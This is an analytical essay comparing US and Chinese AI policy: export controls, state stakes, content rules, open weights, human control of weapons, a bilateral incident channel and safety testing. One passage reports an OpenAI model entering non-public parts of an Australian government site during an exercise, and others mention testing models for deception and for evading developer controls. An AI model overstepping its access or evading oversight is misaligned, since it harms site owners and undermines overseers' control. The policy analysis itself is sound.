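In November 2025, after Trump and Xi had met, both governments suspended their newest measures for a year. The Chinese content rule, due to start that December, never took effect. A year later neither side had repealed its measures. The American ownership rule remains suspended until 10 January 2027, according to *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a notice from BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau. China also extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls by two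 months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It did the same for its controls on 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Later in November 2026 it extended the year-old suspension of its near-ban on gallium and related metals until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

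### China's draft controls on AI

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of banned and restricted exports. According to Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026), the draft would ban exports of AI agents built for national defence and of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Models with 2 trillion or more parameters (the values a model learns in training) could need an export licence. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is above that threshold. The draft also covers some AI chip designs, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

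What counts as an export under the draft matters more than the number of technologies it covers. Suppose a German bank wants to use a Chinese company's new model with 3 trillion parameters. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the draft, the company would not need an export licence to let the bank use the model through a website or programming interface. It would need a licence to install the model on the bank's own servers, because the technology itself would leave China. It would get automatic approval to run the model in its own data centre abroad.

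MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) required exporters to register such transfers from the day of the announcement and gave the public until 15 November to comment. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had registered by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

The Chinese draft resembles part of the US AI Diffusion rule, which Beijing had condemned. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and exempted open-weight models. The draft also sets a size threshold and is more lenient toward open releases. It is unlikely to be retaliation, because Washington had abandoned the rule seventeen months earlier. The draft does not restrict foreign use through apps and interfaces. The US Commerce Department went further in June 2026, when it asked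 Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though it later dropped the request.

A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that the draft targeted no country and that China was following common international practice, since every major economy had export controls. The ministry said it was worried about software that writes and alters malicious code by itself. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the hacking abilities of models like Mythos had alarmed Beijing.

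Both governments therefore had the same reason to act, which makes copying hard to prove. China's position had also changed. A country that mostly imports technology gains little from controlling exports, but as China became a leading exporter of AI, it acquired some of the motives that the United States already had.

### Government shareholdings

American officials used to condemn China for state investment in technology companies. In 2018 the US Trade Representative's report on Chinese trade practices criticised Beijing's state-backed chip fund for steering supposedly private investment. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned grants that Congress had approved for chip factories into a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, an American chip maker. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

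The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, lists other cases in *Trump Brings China-Style Authoritarianism to America*. The U.S. government bought stakes in two mining companies, MP Materials and Trilogy Metals. It obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it a veto over some company decisions. It also demanded 15 percent of chip makers' sales in China in exchange for export licences. Letting companies pay for licences weakens the claim that the controls exist only to keep chips from the Chinese army.

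The think tank says Trump modelled these methods on Beijing's, but its only evidence is that the two are similar. It cites no official who studied Chinese practice, and it concedes that democracies often use industrial policy. Its stronger complaint is that companies may have to support the president politically to be left alone.

State ownership also has American precedents, such as Washington taking about 61 percent of the car maker General Motors in the company's 2009 bankruptcy. The golden share comes from Britain, where the Thatcher government kept special votes in companies it privatised in the 1980s. Chinese state funds later took 1 percent stakes, with special rights, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. The American and Chinese versions therefore have a common origin, as in Galton's objection.

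The stake in MP Materials has a clearer link to China. MP runs the main American rare-earth mine, and the Pentagon invested in July 2025, three months after Beijing began to require licences for some rare-earth exports. Chinese retaliation thus led to American state ownership, although Washington was trying to secure a supply of magnets and didn't need China's example for that.

Both governments have also considered owning part of their leading AI developers. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, wrote in The Wire China in 2026 that the Trump administration was reportedly discussing a stake in OpenAI and other laboratories. China's national AI fund, which started in 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), was reportedly close to investing in DeepSeek.

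Zhang thinks the likeness is superficial. Part of the American case for state ownership, made by both Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders, is that the public should get some of the wealth AI creates. China's fund grew out of its chip fund, and she expects it to use its money to get companies' products working well together. For example, if DeepSeek's widely used models run best on Huawei chips, more developers will buy Huawei chips. She warns that under the American plan, the government may hesitate to enforce safety or competition rules against a company in which it owns shares. The same risk should apply to any government that both owns and regulates a company.

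### What models may say

The Chinese and American rules on the political content of AI look similar in their aims but differ greatly in whom they bind. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state or damages the national image. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It gives "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as an example of the dogma that models should avoid.

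| | China, 2023 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Companies selling language models to federal agencies |
| What the rule leaves out | Research and in-house use, and services offered only abroad | Sales to everyone else |
| What a company risks | An order to correct or suspend the service | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model |

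An American company that never bids for federal work can legally sell the public a chatbot with any politics it likes, while a Chinese company must meet political requirements for any chatbot it offers the public, even if it has no government customers. In China, a service that could influence public opinion also needs an official security assessment.

The order may affect people it does not bind, because a company that trains one model for all its customers might adjust the whole model to keep federal contracts. The company might instead comply with little effort, since the order lets sellers do so by disclosing documents such as the instructions that steer a model. Under the order, the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models in the private market.

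China's rule came two years earlier, but neither government seems to have needed the other's example. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes information control as a central goal of all three of China's main AI regulations, the first from 2021. Regulators compromised with industry, however. An early draft gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content, but regulators later dropped the deadline, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*. Trump's order grew out of a domestic dispute. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers, as Google's Gemini had done in February 2024.

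### Open-weight models

OpenAI and the Trump administration backed open-weight models after a Chinese company's success with them, although the practice did not begin in China. Meta had released its Llama models for download in 2023, and several Chinese companies built on them. Days after DeepSeek made headlines in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness. That August, two weeks after the Trump administration promised in its AI strategy to promote open-weight models, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019.

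This fits mimetic isomorphism better than copying under threat. OpenAI had kept its best models closed for years, then changed course when a competitor did well with open ones. Altman's remark is unusually direct evidence that the Chinese example had some influence. But he spoke for a company, not the government, whose motives included winning foreign customers.

American politicians have condemned the Chinese models. In April 2025 the House committee on competition with China called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security. Two months later members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep federal agencies from using AI made by companies in China and other adversary countries, with limited exceptions.

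These critics objected to DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese state, so they can promote American open models without contradicting themselves. The British, by contrast, condemned gas itself in 1915 before they used it.

China may be growing more cautious about openness as the United States embraces it. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, the heads of Chinese laboratories said the government had not pressed them to close their models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which recorded these remarks, expresses doubt that the laboratories' commitment to openness will last. October's draft would still let companies publish new weights, with approval that the ministry describes as nearly immediate. But if the draft becomes law, companies will need approval before publishing the most advanced models, and the ministry could later slow approvals without writing a new rule.

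## Human control of weapons as a rule that rivals share

The United States and China wrote their export controls and chatbot rules separately, but they have made agreements with each other on human control, the principle that people, not software, decide on the use of force. These agreements are only a sentence or two long, and the two governments describe them differently. Each had already taken its own position, which probably shapes what it thinks it has agreed to.

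### What each government had already promised

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and attack targets on their own once activated, is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban them, but senior officials have to approve most new ones before development and again before troops receive them. Supervised guns that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles are exempt.

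In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, American diplomats called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right amount of judgement differs from one weapon to another. They also said that a person need not control the weapon by hand. An officer who decides where, when and why to switch a weapon on may therefore have exercised enough judgement. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI ordered a new directive, but the 2023 directive applies until the Pentagon replaces it.

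In a December 2021 paper on military AI for a UN conference in Geneva, China called on countries to keep weapon systems under human control, ensure that people can halt them at any time, and hold people responsible for what the weapons do. It also asked major powers not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the Chinese paper's warning about "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" between powers.

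China has defined the weapons it wants to ban very narrowly, even though "control" sounds stricter than "appropriate judgment". In 2018 it told the Geneva talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It listed five features of such weapons: they are lethal, they work without any human intervention, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of the circumstances, and they learn to do things people did not expect. Hardly any army would buy a weapon like that, so the ban would forbid very little. For example, a drone that picks its own targets but obeys a recall order meets the American definition but not the Chinese one.

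### Who signed the international declarations

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague. The United States and China both endorsed its closing statement, a general call for responsible use. During the summit the United States also launched its own political declaration, which is not legally binding. States that endorse the declaration agree to test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

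| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American political declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Stayed out |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Stayed out |
| Summit declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Stayed out | Stayed out |

By 2026 the United States and China were again taking the same position, with both refusing to endorse the declaration from the summit in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remain free. That may describe the American reasoning, but the United States had also changed presidents since the Seoul summit, and the new administration was sceptical of international AI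 rules in general. There is no sign that it refused because China did.

### Lima, November 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the statement in nearly the same words.

The United States made this commitment first. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Britain and France made similar promises that year. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same, and six months later Xi agreed. The dates suggest that China responded to the American request. However, China had already endorsed human control of weapons in general in 2021, and no government is known to have wanted software to decide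 on a nuclear strike, so the promise required both leaders to give up very little.

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), written for a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the Lima consensus as a principle that nuclear weapons are always under human control, and calls it a clear red line. The Lima sentence itself is narrower and covers only the decision to use them. If software sorted the radar data, judged that an attack was under way and recommended a response, and a president approved it, both governments would have kept their word.

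One of the scholars, Sun Chenghao, accepts that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He proposes breaking nuclear systems down into steps, from deployment to decision, and agreeing on red lines for the risky steps. He also wants to extend the principle to other strategic weapons and bring in other nuclear powers.

### Washington, September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. By then the two countries' trade negotiators were the main coordinators on AI because they already met often, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai that cites Reuters. This helps explain why Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has become the main American voice on the subject. In September he said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to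 Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted on its last day in *Before the first AI crisis*. Both governments then published lists of what they had agreed. The Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), includes an "AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, a further exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Separately, the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

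The American list, which Lonergan quotes, is almost the same as the Chinese ministry's, but it uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the Chinese list uses "AI". The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference hardly matters while Washington uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. If Washington later reserved the term for the most powerful models, the two sides could disagree about whether their dialogue covers the simple software that steers a cheap drone.

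The Chinese embassy's account of the leaders' talks, also quoted by Lonergan, included the statement that "AI must be kept under human control". In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share practices for testing models and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each side used the word it had preferred in Geneva, "control" for China and "judgment" for the United States.

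### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length. He described the understanding in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
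- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports no such understanding. It says Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Xi did not mention military decisions, and Xinhua did not attribute any view on AI to Trump. On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

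Beijing's preference for not publishing anything about its armed forces may explain the difference. But the understanding would have suited Beijing's public position, since a Chinese defence spokesman had warned only in March against letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions. It seems more likely that the leaders discussed human control in general terms and that Bessent made the point more specific afterwards. Xi's phrase may also cover much more than weapons. Lonergan points out that China sees AI as a danger to the ruling party's security as well as to international security.

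Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding, but in the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Accusations between the two governments have thus continued alongside the agreement. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

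### What the words leave open

Bessent's three versions would allow different things. The table applies them to three invented cases.

| Case | A person in every decision AI makes | No autonomy for major actions | A person involved in launching a major operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun, set to automatic, shoots down a missile | Broken, unless switching the gun on counts | Kept | Kept |
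| A general orders an offensive, and software then chooses 400 targets | Broken | Unclear | Kept |
| Software detects a missile launch and starts a large counterattack by itself | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Navies have used automatic guns for decades, and neither country is likely to give them up. The first version is therefore too strict to be what the leaders meant, unless setting up a weapon counts as being involved in its decisions. The last version would allow almost anything that follows a general's order.

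The word "major" is also hard to define. The number of weapons used is a poor guide to what counts as major, because sinking one warship might start a war, while firing 50 missiles at empty buildings might be a signal that both sides understand. Nobody can know in advance how the other side will react, and neither government has suggested a threshold.

It is also unclear what the person has to know. One officer who spends two minutes on each of the 400 targets in the second case would need 13 hours and 20 minutes to review them all. At 20 seconds each, the review would take a little over two hours. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by a system called Lavender, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army replied that its analysts examined each target independently. An officer who approves a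 target in 20 seconds is involved, but may know only what the software showed him.

Compliance would be hard to check even if the rule were clearly worded. During the Cold War the United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite, but satellite images can't show whether a person approved a strike. A software update may also allow a drone that once needed approval to attack without it. Ukraine learned that Russia had removed the modems from its V2U drones only by examining the ones it recovered, and a changed line of code is much harder to find than a missing part. Each army could keep tamper-proof records of who approved each strike and show them to the other after an accident. But such records would reveal how it fights, and Sun and his colleagues already consider mutual openness about nuclear systems difficult to achieve.

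The incident channel has similar gaps. Neither government has said publicly who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The American standards agency NIST has done some work on definitions for domestic use. Its report on a May 2026 workshop, announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), counts cyberattacks on AI systems as incidents, along with harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. A large country would have incidents every day by that standard, so a channel between governments needs a much higher threshold.

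In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal exercise. If an American company's model entered a Chinese ministry's network in the same way, Beijing might mistake the accident for espionage. Xiao Qian, another of the Tsinghua scholars, worries that governments will increasingly read system failures as hostile acts. A prompt message would help, but only if Washington had already decided that such cases must be reported and Beijing believed the message.

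### Confidence-building and the Cold War examples

Lonergan argues that the September arrangements are not arms control. Arms control limits what states may have or do, usually with some way to check compliance. The American–Soviet treaties of 1972, for instance, capped missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. The AI dialogue and the incident channel don't restrain either country's AI, change the balance of power between them, or include any enforcement or verification.

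She calls them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. By that standard, the measures would fail if the channel didn't work in a crisis, but not because they lack limits.

The best-known Cold War precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. The hotline limited no weapons, but its technical annex specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio link through Tangier, and the machines each side would supply to the other. Operators tested the line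 constantly.

The hotline proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. The AI channel would carry the same kind of message, but the two governments have so far published nothing about the channel comparable to the annex of 1963.

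The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 went further and regulated behaviour. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear of the other side's formations and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at its ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. According to the usual figures, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the mid-1970s. Unlike Lonergan's measures, the agreement was binding, but it also had no inspectors or penalties.

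The 1972 agreement's vague wording did little harm at sea. It set no minimum distance between ships, but a captain could see whether another ship was aiming its guns at him, and his complaint would reach the annual meeting. An army facing a swarm of drones can't see whether a person chose their targets. The agreement is therefore a better model for rules about visible behaviour, such as how close an uncrewed aircraft may fly to a crewed one, than for a rule about decisions made inside a command post.

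The record of such measures between the United States and China is also less encouraging than the record between the United States and the Soviet Union. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador had trouble getting Chinese officials to answer his calls. The two defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In 2014 the two countries agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of its aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the decade before.

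One common explanation is that Chinese leaders saw little reason to make it safer for American forces to operate near their coast. The Soviet navy, by contrast, sailed all over the world and ran the same risks as the American one. AI incidents are closer to the Soviet case because either country's models could cause trouble in the other, so Beijing has more to gain from this channel than from the earlier ones.

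### Whether the wording has changed a programme

There is no public evidence that either government has cancelled or redesigned a weapon because of these agreements. In December 2024, a month after the Lima meeting, Congress declared in the annual defence law that AI must not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The law was probably not a result of Lima, because Congress had started work on it months before the meeting and the Pentagon had made its own promise in 2022.

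In early 2026, by contrast, the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for refusing to drop its contractual ban on lethal autonomous warfare. American promises were narrow enough to allow this, since Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons and the Lima sentence covers only nuclear ones. The Chinese army kept asking companies for AI to advise commanders and guide unmanned vehicles, which the agreements don't forbid either.

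The two governments have moved closer in what they say about human control, but it is unclear whether their practices have changed. It is especially easy for states to adopt this rule without changing what they do, because outsiders can't observe their conduct. Both states would probably have kept people in charge of nuclear decisions even without an agreement, since no leader wants to hand that power to a machine.

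The new American directive should provide some evidence of whether the Shenzhen understanding had an effect. If the Pentagon defines "major military actions" and requires a person to approve them, the understanding may have played a part, although Trump had ordered the directive and asked for controllable systems five months before Shenzhen. Keeping the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would suggest that nothing changed.

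Chinese purchasing documents like those the Georgetown researchers collected offer a similar test. Suppose that 5 percent of the army's requests for unmanned weapons included a recall link or an approval step before the Lima meeting, and 30 percent did three years later. That would be a real change in practice, but to credit the agreements, researchers would also have to check whether armies with no such agreement had started asking for the same features, perhaps because their drones kept hitting the wrong targets.

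The incident channel might provide the clearest evidence, because a government can't use it without making a concession. If Beijing or Washington reported an accident with one of its own military systems before the other side found out, it would be accepting embarrassment for the sake of the arrangement.

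## Safety institutes and testing before release

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 will be of little use unless each government has people who can judge how dangerous a model is. Since 2023, several governments have set up safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and develop ways to measure their risks. Britain and the United States founded the first two, and China announced its own in 2025. The American and Chinese governments now also have procedures to examine models before companies release them, though the two look for different things.

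### Three institutes

In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI at Bletchley Park and invited China, a controversial decision. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the British and American governments both announced their AI safety institutes there. The British institute grew out of an existing taskforce and began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. It tests, for example, whether a model makes it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, leaving out bias and freedom of speech.

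The American institute belongs to NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before release. Its founding director left soon after President Trump took office, and in June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Singer and colleagues say it kept many of its core functions. The department also gave it the new task of looking for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in the AI of America's adversaries.

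China presented its AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Its address is at Tsinghua. The best-known people behind it are Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet.

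| | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | China AI Safety and Development Association |
| Who runs it | The science ministry | NIST, in the Commerce Department | A network centred on Tsinghua University |
| Does it test models? | Yes | Yes | No, but several members do |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | No |

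### How a profession carries practices across a rivalry

Much of the spread of safety institutes and pre-release testing fits what DiMaggio and Powell call normative isomorphism, in which practices pass through shared professions. A small group of scientists read the same papers and come to share a worry. They sign statements together and meet at summits, where officials hear them. They then advise their own governments, which need experts and have few others to ask.

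Singer and colleagues trace these steps. In May 2023 leading Chinese academics signed a one-sentence statement, published in San Francisco, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A year later Yao and Xue co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sat on the advisory panel of an international safety report that the British government commissioned. In June 2024 Max Tegmark, a physicist based in the United States, raised the idea of a Chinese safety institute at a conference in Beijing, and several Chinese panellists liked it. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become that institute, and some put up websites claiming they already were.

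Company promises spread the same way. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers from several countries promised to publish the level of risk at which they would take protective measures. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined in February 2025. In December 2024 a Chinese industry alliance published its own promises, with 17 signatories including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that they closely mirror the Seoul text. By the autumn of 2025 none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul text had done what they promised, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. DeepSeek did not sign the second round of Chinese commitments.

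Test methods provide the strongest evidence of a common source. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as deception. It ran them with Inspect, software that the British institute had written and given away, rather than writing its own. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the Chinese researchers had moved closer to American and British ones in the risks they studied and the methods they used.

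China copied other countries in setting up a safety institute, but it is hard to call this copying a rival. The software came from Britain, and by the time of the Paris summit ten jurisdictions had safety institutes, most of them with no quarrel with either Washington or Beijing. *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, by Elmgren and Guest, lists Japan, Singapore and Canada among the countries that followed Britain and the United States. China would probably have wanted an institute even without an American one, because it would still have wanted to attend the other institutes' meetings. It also took the form of its institute from elsewhere, since Canada, France and India had already made networks out of existing organisations.

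Chinese concern about AI safety did not come entirely from abroad either. Some Chinese scientists had been concerned since the late 2010s. In 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, a committee that Xue chaired for the science ministry called for AI to always remain under human control. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey that Elmgren and Guest wrote for the American think tank IAPS, found that some Chinese bodies with government links were already doing work like that of the British and American institutes. Foreign contacts seem to have given these people an accepted model to point to and more standing at home.

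Rivalry can limit contact between American and Chinese AI safety researchers. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's AI safety network, on its Entity List. The listing restricts trade and still allows scientists to talk, but according to AI Frontiers it will probably discourage them, because it is unclear where technical conversation ends and technology transfer begins. Third countries can maintain some contact instead. Singapore has worked with the same academy on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

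### Counterpart or contact office

The list of side events at the Paris summit described the Chinese association as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* That description was generous, since Singer and colleagues could find no staff, research team or budget of the association's own. Its website was only in English, an odd choice for a body meant to guide Chinese companies. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order.

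Singer and colleagues conclude that Beijing backed the association mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. This fits Meyer and Rowan's argument that organisations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy, even when those structures have little effect on the work they do. A government that wants to join a group of safety institutes needs a body that resembles one, whether or not that body does the same work.

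But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), one of the network's two members under the industry ministry, has tested models since April 2024. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated the risk as "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes this year's round, in which companies register and CAICT tests their models in June and July, then issues certificates. This is more testing than many countries with a formal institute can show. But participation is voluntary, and CAICT reports most results without naming the model, so customers learn little about any particular product.

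The association was still mostly a host when it held a closed workshop during the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), more than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States and India. The speakers all reported on work by member institutions. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scheme for grading how well organisations manage safety.

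The association may lose even its role as China's main channel abroad. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted in 2025 that a new international organisation would replace it in that role. China launched that body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July 2026. The association still describes itself as representing China, but for now it is best understood as a contact office backed by real laboratories. An American official who wanted to compare test results would do better to approach CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory.

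### China's filing, step by step

The Cyberspace Administration of China, rather than any of these bodies, decides whether a Chinese chatbot may be released to the public. It is the country's internet regulator and also enforces the rules on political content. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and a filing before publicly offering a generative AI service that could influence opinion.

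1. The company works out which procedure applies. If it has trained or adapted its own model, it needs the full filing. If its app merely calls a model that another company has already filed, it can register with the local office, which is much quicker.
2. It checks its training data. Under a standard that the technical committee TC260 published in February 2024, staff must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and find at least 96 percent of them acceptable.
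3. It tests the model's answers against 31 listed risks. The first group on the list concerns "core socialist values" and includes subversion and separatism. Other groups cover discrimination, trade secrets and personal rights.
4. It sends the results to the internet regulator's office in its province, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its user agreement.
5. Provincial officials read the file and question the model themselves. They can send it back for changes.
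6. The regulator in Beijing carries out its own review and, if satisfied, publishes the service's name and filing number.

The standard sets the pass marks for the third step. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company must also test the model on 300 questions it should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 285, and 300 it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 15. The questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups. To pass, a model therefore has to give approved answers on political topics rather than avoid them altogether.

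By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services. Officials call the process a filing, but it resembles a licence because a company can't lawfully open its service to the public without a filing number. The process mainly tests what a model says to ordinary users, and gives much less weight to whether the model could help with a cyberattack or evade its developer's controls. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, quoted in ChinAI, says that for those dangers China relies on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". It does not require regular red-teaming.

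### The American order of June 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's testing requirements on his first day back in office, and for more than a year his administration kept the government out of release decisions. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that partly restored its role. Austin and Barsky (2026), two lawyers at Holland & Knight, call this a notable shift for an administration that had championed a nearly hands-off approach.

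According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary, the procedure begins with a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyberspace, which the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to build. The agencies also had to choose the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". By 1 August they had to design a framework under which developers could show them such models before release. Officials would have up to 30 days to look for risks to national security. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is not among the three agencies.

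The developer then decides whether to release the model. Participation is voluntary, and according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order expressly disclaims any authority to license models or require clearance before release. If the agencies found that a submitted model could break into hospital networks unaided, they could warn the company, ask it to wait and prepare defences, but the order does not let them forbid the release.

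| | Chinese filing | American order |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Public services that could influence opinion | Models above a secret score for cyber ability |
| What officials look for | Mostly unlawful or politically unacceptable answers | Cyber ability and other national security risks |
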